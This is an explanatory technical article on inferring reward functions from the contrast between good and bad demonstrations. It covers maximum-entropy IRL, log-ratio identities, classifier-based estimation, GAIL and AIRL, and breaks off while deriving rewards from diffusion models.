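# Inferring reward functions by contrasting good and bad behaviour

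## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is expert data a problem?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state and action, or to a whole output, for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning from plain imitation, which learns how an expert does a task but not why the expert does it that way. Inferring the reward takes more work, but the reward can still guide an agent after the environment or task has changed and copied behaviour no longer fits.

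Driving is the usual example. Suppose a company has two piles of recordings, one from careful drivers and one from careless drivers, and nobody has written down a reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose driving as a task where it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade one aim off against another. Jordan Alexander gives an example in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), where someone would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. The classical methods would ignore the careless pile and treat the careful drivers as if they drove perfectly. Could a learner do better by using the differences between the two piles, and would it then still need a near-perfect driver in the data?

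### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$. For a car, the state might be its position, its speed and the surrounding traffic, and the actions might be braking, accelerating and steering. Braking on a wet road usually slows the car but occasionally causes a skid. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

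A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state: at an amber light, say, brake with probability 0.9 and drive on with probability 0.1. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single trip. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it:

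$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at each of three time steps gives a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

One more definition saves a lot of work later. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as

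$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\}\Big].$$

A car that spends its first time step on a slip road and every later one cruising on the motorway has, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an occupancy of 0.1 on the slip road and 0.9 on the motorway. The expected return of any policy is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure $d^{\pi}$. Two drivers with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward, so we can compare two drivers by comparing their lists of weights.

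### The classical problem and its many answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". In symbols: given the expert's policy $\pi_E$, find a reward $r$ under which no other policy has a higher expected return. For a finite set of states with a reward that depends on the state alone, they turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Write $P_E$ for the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, $P_a$ for the matrix under some other action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards. The list $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R$ then gives the worth of each state to a driver who goes on behaving like the expert. The expert is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every other action $a$,

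$$P_E V \ge P_a V.$$

The left side is the average value of the states that the expert's action leads to, and the right side is the average value of the states that the alternative leads to. The condition holds when deviating once from the expert's action never takes the car to states that are better on average. These inequalities are linear in $R$, so the search for $R$ is a linear programme.

Unfortunately $R = 0$ satisfies all of them. If nothing is worth anything, every policy is optimal, the expert's included. Multiplying a valid reward by a positive constant gives another valid reward. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which needs a reward that may also depend on the next state $s'$. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and set

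$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the discounted $\gamma\Phi(s')$ added at one step cancels the discounted $-\Phi(s)$ added at the next. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the trip began and not on what the driver did. For example, if $\Phi$ is minus the distance from home, moving closer to home brings a larger bonus at that step, but the total discounted bonus for getting home is the same by every route. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change except positive scaling may alter the optimal policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process.

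Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem called reward ambiguity. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that differences in scale and shaping never change the optimal policy, so a user who only wants a good driver can ignore them. The harmful ambiguity is between rewards that agree wherever the expert went and disagree elsewhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited trajectories from an optimal policy leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the policy never visits, except that the transitions leading there may have to offset it so that the detour does not become attractive. A careful driver never tailgates a lorry at high speed, so recordings of careful driving contain almost no information about how bad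 each way of doing it would be. Careless drivers do tailgate, which is reason enough to keep their recordings too.

Ng and Russell's own remedy already involved a contrast. Among the rewards that make the expert optimal, they looked for one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from suboptimal ones. In one version they maximised the gap between the expert's action and the next best, bounded the rewards so that the gap could not grow without limit, and penalised large rewards to keep the answer simple. Their algorithm for recorded trajectories generates the policies it compares with the expert's. It starts with a random policy, finds a reward under which the expert does better, computes the best policy for that reward, adds this policy to the comparison set and repeats. The algorithm therefore makes up the bad behaviour instead of learning from real examples, and it still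 requires the expert to be optimal. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal demonstrators as an important open problem.

### Maximum entropy, and a demonstrator who errs the same way every time

Real demonstrators are not optimal. Often no interesting reward makes their behaviour optimal, and then the inequalities above have only useless solutions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demand for optimality with a probability model. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, with unknown weights $\theta$. Abbeel and Ng had shown that a learner whose average feature counts match the expert's earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Many distributions over trajectories match the counts, so Ziebart and colleagues took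 the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. In an environment without randomness it has the form

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{G_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $G_\theta(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory under the weights $\theta$ and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory's probability therefore grows exponentially with its return. A route whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose return is higher by 3 about 20 times as likely. Routes with equal returns are equally likely, which was not true of earlier models that assigned probabilities one action at a time. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, an action-by-action model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%.

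Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states. On trips held back from training, the method's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and an earlier method that looks for a reward with a wide margin gave 75.3%.

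Taxi drivers know the city, and their lapses are fairly haphazard, which suits the model well. Gleave and Toyer explain that a closely related version of the method treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Such mistakes can be informative, because how often a driver takes the worse road indicates how much worse it is. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator errs in the assumed way, with a known amount of randomness, the demonstrations also determine the scale of the reward. The reward can then vary only by shaping and by redistribution among the possible next states that leaves the average for each action unchanged.

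But careless drivers make systematic mistakes. Suppose they drive through amber lights eight times in ten. In a one-step choice between driving on and braking, the maximum-entropy model fits these data best when the reward for driving on is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than the reward for braking. More recordings of the same drivers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error, because each step of the fitting procedure raises the weight of every feature that is more frequent in the recordings than in the model's current predictions, whether or not the behaviour was good. Kim and colleagues note that maximum likelihood tends to assign higher reward to state-action pairs that demonstrators visit often, even when visiting them was a bad idea.

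They first tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent. There were up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew the correct action at only one portal and otherwise walked as if the portals did not exist. They scored each learned reward by its suboptimality gap, which is the highest return possible under that reward minus the return it gives the truly optimal policy. A perfect score is zero. The maximum-entropy method had an average gap of 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. With twenty, every portal had an expert, but the method fits the pooled behaviour, and at each portal nineteen of the twenty demonstrators did not know the correct action.

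In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems solved by calling tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and produced wrong calls for the rest. The maximum-entropy reward scored the correct response above a slightly flawed one only 32.3% of the time, while a reward that scored every response the same would get 50%. The researchers were promoting a rival method and chose settings in which the errors coincide, so these figures don't show how well the maximum-entropy method works on ordinary human data. They do show that adding demonstrators doesn't fix the problem when the demonstrators share a mistake. Giving more weight to the better ones would hardly help either, since all of them are about equally poor.

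### Three ways to supply a contrast

Something other than frequency has to indicate which behaviour is better. A person's judgement is the obvious candidate, since a poor driver can still watch two trips and tell which was safer. The usual model of such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that someone prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}},$$

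where $\beta$ sets how reliable the judge is. With $\beta = 1$ and returns that differ by 1, the judge picks the better trip about 73% of the time. The exponential is the same as in the maximum-entropy model, but the evidence is different: what counts is which trip the judge chose, and it no longer matters how many drivers behave that way. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons can pin a reward down very tightly. If judges compare arbitrary fragments of trajectories and err exactly as the formula describes, unlimited data leave nothing open except the rewards of transitions that cannot happen. Oddly, a judge who never errs reveals less, because flawless answers give only the order of the returns and not the distances between them.

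Knowing which behaviour is better also rules out the all-zero reward, which gives careful and careless driving the same return. It does not rule out shaping, which adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the returns of two trips from the same starting point and so leaves the difference between them unchanged. A contrast therefore removes only some of the ambiguity, and how much it removes depends on which behaviours one compares.

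*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) infers a reward by comparing two trained models, a base model of low-reward or exploratory behaviour and a good model of high-reward behaviour. The method finds the reward that would turn the base model into the good one. For models that give probabilities, this reward is closely tied to the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The method needs no written reward and no access to the environment, but it does need near-optimal behaviour, because the formal set-up assumes that the good model generates trajectories that are optimal under the unknown reward. If the good model were only decent, the result would presumably be a reward for decent behaviour.

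Another option is to label the recordings themselves as good or bad, or as successes and failures. According to Kim and colleagues, Shiarlis and colleagues showed in 2016 that adding failed demonstrations to successful ones can reduce reward ambiguity. The learner usually still tries to reproduce the good recordings, so they have to be worth reproducing, though they need not be optimal. The bad recordings add evidence from states that good drivers avoid.

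A learner can do without near-optimal behaviour entirely only when the demonstrators come with a ranking or a stated level of quality, and even then not in every method. Poiani and colleagues use suboptimal demonstrators to narrow down the reward, but also assume an optimal one. Ranking methods do not need an optimal demonstrator, and are meant to extrapolate from worse and better behaviour to behaviour better than any demonstrated. Kim and colleagues do not need one either, but they require an upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap. Given those bounds, one of their guarantees requires only that the demonstrators' combined data has sufficient coverage. They acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose values and tightening them gradually. A ranking is easier to obtain, but it does not help with two equally good drivers when one is good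 on motorways and the other at parking.

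## Why does the difference between good and bad behaviour contain a reward?

Labelling one set of trips as better than another only ranks the sets, but a reward function assigns numbers. Getting those numbers requires an assumption about how good behaviour differs from ordinary behaviour. The usual assumption is that good drivers share everyone else's habits but choose trips with higher returns more often than those habits alone would lead them to.

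### The log-ratio identity

Let $p_{\text{base}}(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under the base behaviour and $p_{\text{good}}(\tau)$ its probability under the good behaviour. Suppose the good behaviour is whichever distribution $p$ makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[G(\tau)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

as large as possible. The first term is the average return. In the second, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log (p/q)]$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The temperature $\alpha$ is the price of departing from the base.

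To find the maximum, define a candidate that reweights the base by the exponential of the return:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,e^{G(\tau)/\alpha}, \qquad Z=\sum_\tau p_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,e^{G(\tau)/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $G(\tau)=\alpha\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau)}+\alpha\log Z$. Putting this expression for $G$ into the objective turns it into $\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it vanishes only at $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the good behaviour. Therefore

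$$G(\tau)=\alpha\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau)}+\alpha\log Z.$$

The return of a trajectory is the temperature $\alpha$ times the log ratio, plus a constant. Both $\alpha$ and the constant are unknown, so the two distributions determine the return only up to scale and an additive constant. The constant also depends on where the trip starts, so log ratios can compare two routes home from the office but not a trip from the office with a trip from the airport. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity for language models, where the constant changes with the prompt. Nuti and colleagues' relative reward for diffusion models uses the same factorisation, a prior over trajectories times a term for how good each one is.

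In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) derived the reweighting formula differently. They looked for the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to a baseline policy while matching the demonstrator's average feature counts to within a tolerance. This distribution is the baseline multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and the weights define the reward. They point out that the demonstrator need not be optimal. If the baseline gives every trajectory the same probability, the formula becomes the maximum-entropy model.

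Three routes between the same two points show how the log ratio differs from a count. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the two groups of drivers choose as follows.

| Route | Base drivers | Good drivers | Log ratio | Shares if the reward doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

Good drivers take route 3 three times as often as base drivers do, and they take route 1 less often, so route 3 has the highest reward. A method that counts good trips would instead score route 1 highest, because half of the good drivers take it. Route 1 is still the most common route among good drivers only because it is so common among base drivers.

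The last column comes from multiplying each base share by the square of its ratio, then rescaling so the shares add up to one. With the doubled reward, route 3 overtakes route 1 and reaches 62%, although only 30% of the good drivers took it. A reward learned from decent drivers could in this way produce better driving than theirs, but whether it does depends on what the base drivers were doing.

Boularias and colleagues tested their relative-entropy method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where attempts to accelerate or brake succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. They gave it ten expert demonstrations and a set of trips with randomly chosen actions. The method did not need the transition probabilities, because they are the same in both distributions and cancel. The learned reward was close to the true one, and the best policy for it was nearly optimal. On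 a 50-by-50 grid, the method learned a reward similar to the true one with ten random trajectories, while a maximum-entropy method that had to estimate the transitions missed the large reward at the goal. Random trips are easy to generate, but the demonstrations in both tests came from an expert.

### What the bad data stand for

The identity holds for any base behaviour, because any two distributions have a ratio, but it doesn't establish that this ratio is the good drivers' own reward.

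In the simplest case, the base is a neutral prior that reflects road layout, habit or chance, but no goal. Random actions are an example. The log ratio is then the good drivers' return divided by the temperature, up to a constant.

But careless drivers usually want something too. Suppose both groups start from the same habits $p_0$ and have the same temperature, but the base drivers pursue a return $G_{\text{base}}$ and the good drivers a return $G_{\text{good}}$. Each distribution is then $p_0$ reweighted by its own exponential. The habits cancel in the ratio, leaving

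$$\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau)}=\frac{G_{\text{good}}(\tau)-G_{\text{base}}(\tau)}{\alpha}+\text{constant}.$$

The log ratio is now a difference of two rewards, so anything that both groups value equally cancels out. If careless and careful drivers value arriving early equally, but only careful drivers also want to avoid crashes, the difference contains just the reward for avoiding crashes. A car trained from scratch on this difference could get a perfect score by staying in the garage, because it gets no reward for arriving.

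A third possibility is that the base drivers have the same goal and are merely noisier, with a temperature $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ above the good drivers' $\alpha_{\text{good}}$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau)}=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{good}}}-\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{base}}}\right)G(\tau)+\text{constant},$$

which is a positive multiple of the true return, so it ranks every trip correctly. With temperatures of 1 and 2 the multiple is a half. With temperatures of 1 and 1.1 it is about 0.09, and small errors in the estimated probabilities could easily swamp it. Really bad drivers are more useful here than slightly bad ones.

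If neither group has a habitual preference among the routes, the three-route data rule out the explanation that both groups share a goal and differ only in noise. Base drivers take route 2 twice as often as route 3, while good drivers take route 3 more often than route 2, and noise alone cannot reverse that order.

The data fit both of the other two explanations, which imply different best routes, so choosing between them requires knowing where the base data came from. If the base shares are only habit, good drivers value route 3 most. If the shares reflect another goal, good drivers still prefer route 1. Their own return for it is $\log(0.5/0.3)\approx 0.51$ higher than for route 3, compared with a gap of $\log 7\approx 1.95$ for the base drivers.

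Adding the log ratio at its original strength to the base behaviour reproduces the good behaviour under every explanation, because $p_{\text{base}}\times p_{\text{good}}/p_{\text{base}}=p_{\text{good}}$. The choice of explanation matters when someone removes the base or scales up the reward. If the base drivers had another goal, doubling the reward makes the effective goal $2G_{\text{good}}-G_{\text{base}}$, which exaggerates the differences between the two groups. The 62% on route 3 would then be an overshoot.

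### One step at a time

Policies choose actions, not whole trips, so most methods compare the probabilities of single actions. Let the good driver collect the reward at each step and pay $\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}$ for departing from the base policy. Write $V(s)$ for the most that such a driver can expect from state $s$ onwards, payments included, and

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a]$$

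for the reward of one action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The argument about trajectories now applies within a single state, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of the return. The good policy is the base policy reweighted by $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the normalising constant is $e^{V(s)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a]-V(s).$$

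The right side is the action's advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. In *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, Uchibe and Doya (2020) derive a more general version in which the driver also earns a bonus for unpredictability.

An advantage differs from an immediate reward. At a fork, for example, a slip road gives a reward of 0 and leads to a stretch of motorway that gives 2, while a town street gives 1 and ends the trip. Base drivers choose evenly, and $\alpha=\gamma=1$. Then $Q$ is 2 for the slip road and 1 for the street, and $V=\log(0.5e^2+0.5e^1)\approx 1.62$. The advantages are 0.38 and −0.62, and good drivers take the slip road about 73% of the time. The slip road has the higher log ratio despite its lower immediate reward, because the log ratio includes the later reward from the motorway.

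If the motorway closes, the slip road gives no reward and leads nowhere, so the street is better by 1. The old log ratio is still higher for the slip road, by 1. When each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage is the true reward after potential-based shaping with $V$ as the potential. Maximising the advantage therefore produces the right behaviour on the roads where the recordings were made, but is not guaranteed to on other roads. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward entangled with the environment.

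More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for agents of this type, any value function is consistent with the agent's behaviour, each with a different reward. Identifying one reward requires a further assumption, for example that the reward depends only on the state.

An early method avoided the choice by estimating only the value function, $V$. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes work from 2010 by Dvijotham and Todorov, who treated behaviour as a rescaled version of passive dynamics, meaning how the system moves when nobody controls it. They estimated $V$ directly, so they did not have to solve a planning problem repeatedly. However, a value function may be useful only where the dynamics resemble those in the data.

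### From steps back to trips, and what luck leaves over

Adding up the advantages along a trip recovers the return. If every action has a certain outcome, the values cancel from step to step as the potentials do in shaping, and if the value is zero once the trip is over,

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t|s_t)}=G(\tau)-V(s_0).$$

At the fork, the motorway trip has a return of 2, and subtracting $V(s_0)=1.62$ gives 0.38, which matches the left side. Without discounting, the left side is $\alpha$ times the log ratio of the whole trajectory, and $V(s_0)$ is the constant $\alpha\log Z$. With discounting, the left side weights the logarithm at each step by $\gamma^t$. Comparing the probabilities of two whole trips leaves these weights out. The unweighted sum equals the undiscounted rewards minus $V(s_0)$, minus a further $(1-\gamma)V(s_t)$ for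 every later state, so it penalises trips for passing through valuable states.

When outcomes are random, the cancellation is incomplete. The right side becomes

$$G(\tau)-V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\,|\,s_t,a_t]-V(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

The extra sum is the value the driver could expect minus the value that turned up, a difference due to luck. Suppose braking on a wet road leads nine times in ten to a safe stop worth 0 and once in ten to a skid worth −10, for an expected value of −1. The log ratio counts both outcomes as −1, because the driver made the same choice with the same probability. It overstates the value of a trip with a skid by 9 and understates the value of a trip without one by 1, and these errors average out to zero. The log ratio therefore gives the correct expected return of any policy, up to the constant, but not the return of a single recording. This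 makes it suitable for training a driver, but not for showing an insurer which trips went badly.

Applying the trajectory formula to a random environment causes a different error. Gleave and Toyer describe a choice between a sure path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 otherwise. The formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select for a penalty of $\log 2$. For a small enough discount factor, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the sure path always has the higher expected return. The racetrack results suggest that this flaw is not always harmful, since actions there also failed at random.

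### A classifier can estimate the ratio

Using this approach requires computing the ratio, but the recordings don't include probabilities. One option is to fit a separate model to each set of recordings and divide their probabilities, but *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) warns that for text the errors of the two models accumulate. It is often easier to train a classifier to guess which set a recording came from.

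Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's probability that a recording $x$ is good, and train it on equally many good and bad recordings with the usual logarithmic loss. The contribution of $x$ to the average loss is proportional to

$$-p_{\text{good}}(x)\log D(x)-p_{\text{base}}(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{1-D(x)}$. The loss is convex in $D(x)$, so this is the minimum, and rearranging gives

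$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{base}}(x)},\qquad \log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log ratio. With 100 trips from each group, route 3 appears 30 times among the good trips and 10 times among the base trips. The ideal classifier therefore assigns a trip on route 3 a 0.75 probability of being good, and the log-odds are $\log 3\approx 1.10$, as in the table.

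When the piles differ in size, we correct the log-odds by adding $\log(N_{\text{base}}/N_{\text{good}})$, where $N_{\text{base}}$ and $N_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of recordings in the two piles. *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) derives this correction from Bayes' rule. With 1,000 base trips instead of 100, route 3 appears 100 times among them and the log-odds fall to −1.20. Adding $\log 10\approx 2.30$ brings them back to 1.10. The correction is the same for every recording, so leaving it out shifts all the rewards equally and does not change their order.

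Training the classifier on single steps creates a subtler problem, because good and base drivers differ both in what they do in a given state and in which states they reach. The log ratio of state-action pairs is the log ratio of the states plus the log ratio of the policies, and only the policy term is the advantage. Uchibe and Doya train one classifier on states alone and use it to remove the states' contribution from a second classifier trained on whole steps.

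Uchibe avoided the problem by collecting the good and base data from the same states. Three people played six Atari games, producing 1.5 million frames. For each state in their play, he had the simulator take one random action and recorded the next state. The two datasets could therefore differ only in what followed each state. He built the classifier's log-odds as $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, with separate networks for the reward $r$ and the value $V$, so training the classifier fitted both. The resulting players scored better than ones that only copied the humans. A player trained on the game's real score also learned much faster when given the learned value function. The method needs competent human play and a simulator that can return to any state, which isn't possible on a real road.

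### The contrast inside classical methods

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm, the maximum-entropy method makes up its own bad behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the learner is the policy that the current reward produces. Each update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes, so the learner's own attempts serve as the bad data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that with no restriction on the reward, this process ends when the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's. They interpret the rewards as something like prices that enforce the match: if the learner visits a state-action pair too rarely, its price goes up.

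Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, replaces the step that sets the reward with a classifier. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a loop in which the learner produces trajectories, the classifier takes a training step to distinguish them from the expert's, and the learner takes a step towards behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. GAIL needs expert recordings and an environment in which the learner can practise. It yields a policy but no lasting reward. As Fu and colleagues point out, once the learner has succeeded, the classifier can only output 0.5 everywhere, so its log-odds are zero for good and bad actions alike.

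Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, keeps a reward by building the learner's policy $\pi$ into the classifier:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The log-odds are $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$. When training succeeds, $\pi$ equals the expert's policy and the log-odds are zero, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1, this logarithm is the expert's advantage.

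To turn the advantage into a reward that works in other environments, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. They proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if outcomes are certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition called decomposability. Gleave and Toyer explain the condition with a grid coloured like a chessboard. If the agent must move to a neighbouring cell at every step, the colour always changes, and the method cannot be used to compare the rewards of white cells with those of black ones. Allowing the agent to stay put fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard benchmark tasks meet the condition. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same. When it changed after training, AIRL's state-only reward still led to optimal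 or nearly optimal behaviour, while GAIL failed.

AIRL contrasts the expert with a learner during training, but its final reward does not depend on the learner. That reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which equals, up to a constant, the log ratio between the expert's policy and one that picks actions at random. AIRL therefore ends up comparing its demonstrators with a neutral prior. Given only the careless drivers at the amber light, it would score driving on 1.39 higher than braking, as the maximum-entropy method does.

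Now suppose there are also recordings of careful drivers, who go through three times in ten. AIRL applied to them alone would score braking $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ above driving on. The log ratio of careful to careless drivers raises this gap to 2.23 by adding the careless drivers' 1.39 gap in favour of driving on. If the careless drivers were acting only out of habit, the careful drivers value braking 2.23 more than driving on. If the careless drivers were in a hurry, the careful drivers' own preference is still 0.85, and the other 1.39 comes from reversing the careless drivers' preference.

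## How can a reward be extracted from two diffusion models?

Diffusion models generate images, and some robot planners also use them. A diffusion model outputs the direction in which to change a trajectory to make it more probable, rather than the trajectory's probability, so the log-ratio method does not apply directly. Subtracting the base model's direction from the good model's gives the slope of the log ratio, and the remaining problem is to recover the log ratio from its slope.

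### Planning a trip by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, engineers first spoil the data. In the simplest version they take a clean example $x_0$ and add random noise,

$$x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma_t$ grows with the diffusion time $t$ (which has nothing to do with time on the road). A neural network learns to guess $x_0$ from $x_t$. To generate a new example, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network's guesses to remove the noise in many small steps.

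Write $p_t$ for the density of examples at noise level $t$. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, is called the score. Tweedie's formula, which Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, use to convert between guesses and scores, reads for this kind of noise

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_0\,|\,x_t=x]-x}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

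The score points from the noisy example towards the average of the clean examples that could have produced it. For example, if a noisy recording puts a car 3 metres from the kerb, the network estimates the clean distance as 1 metre, and $\sigma_t=2$, then the score is $(1-3)/4=-0.5$. Near that point, moving the car one metre further from the kerb lowers the log density by about 0.5.

Nuti and colleagues write the sampling procedure in continuous time, as an equation that a computer solves backwards from large $t$ to zero:

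$$dx=\big[f(x,t)-g(t)^2\,s(x,t)\big]\,dt+g(t)\,dw.$$

Here $s$ is the network's estimate of the score, $g$ sets the amount of noise, $w$ is the source of randomness, and $f$ describes any systematic shrinking of the data as noise is added. Because time runs backwards, the score term moves $x$ towards higher density despite its minus sign.

Their planner is Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022. Diffuser treats a trajectory as one example, a table with a state and an action for each time step. It denoises all the rows together, carries out the first action and plans again. Holding the first and last states fixed during denoising produces a trip between two given points. A model trained on aimless driving will produce plausible trips with no particular destination.

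To make such a model go somewhere, one can steer it. Let $y$ be the event that a trip is optimal. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x\,|\,y)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\nabla_x\log p_t(y\,|\,x).$$

The first term on the right is the score of the unsteered model. The second is the gradient of a function $\rho(x,t)$ that a separate network can represent. Adding this gradient at every denoising step is called classifier guidance, and users often multiply it by a guidance scale $\omega$ to adjust the strength of the steering. Nuti and colleagues reverse this procedure. Given an unsteered model and a good one, they look for the $\rho$ that would steer the first into the second, and they call it the relative reward.

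They write the probability that a step is optimal as $e^{-r}$, so a larger $r$ is worse. The formulas here use the more common $e^{r}$, so that a higher reward is better. For $e^{r}$ to be a probability, rewards must be zero or negative, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant from all of them.

### What the relative reward means at each noise level

Suppose the good model's clean trips follow the base distribution reweighted by $e^{G(x_0)}$, where $G$ is the return and the temperature is 1. Adding the same noise to both distributions and dividing gives

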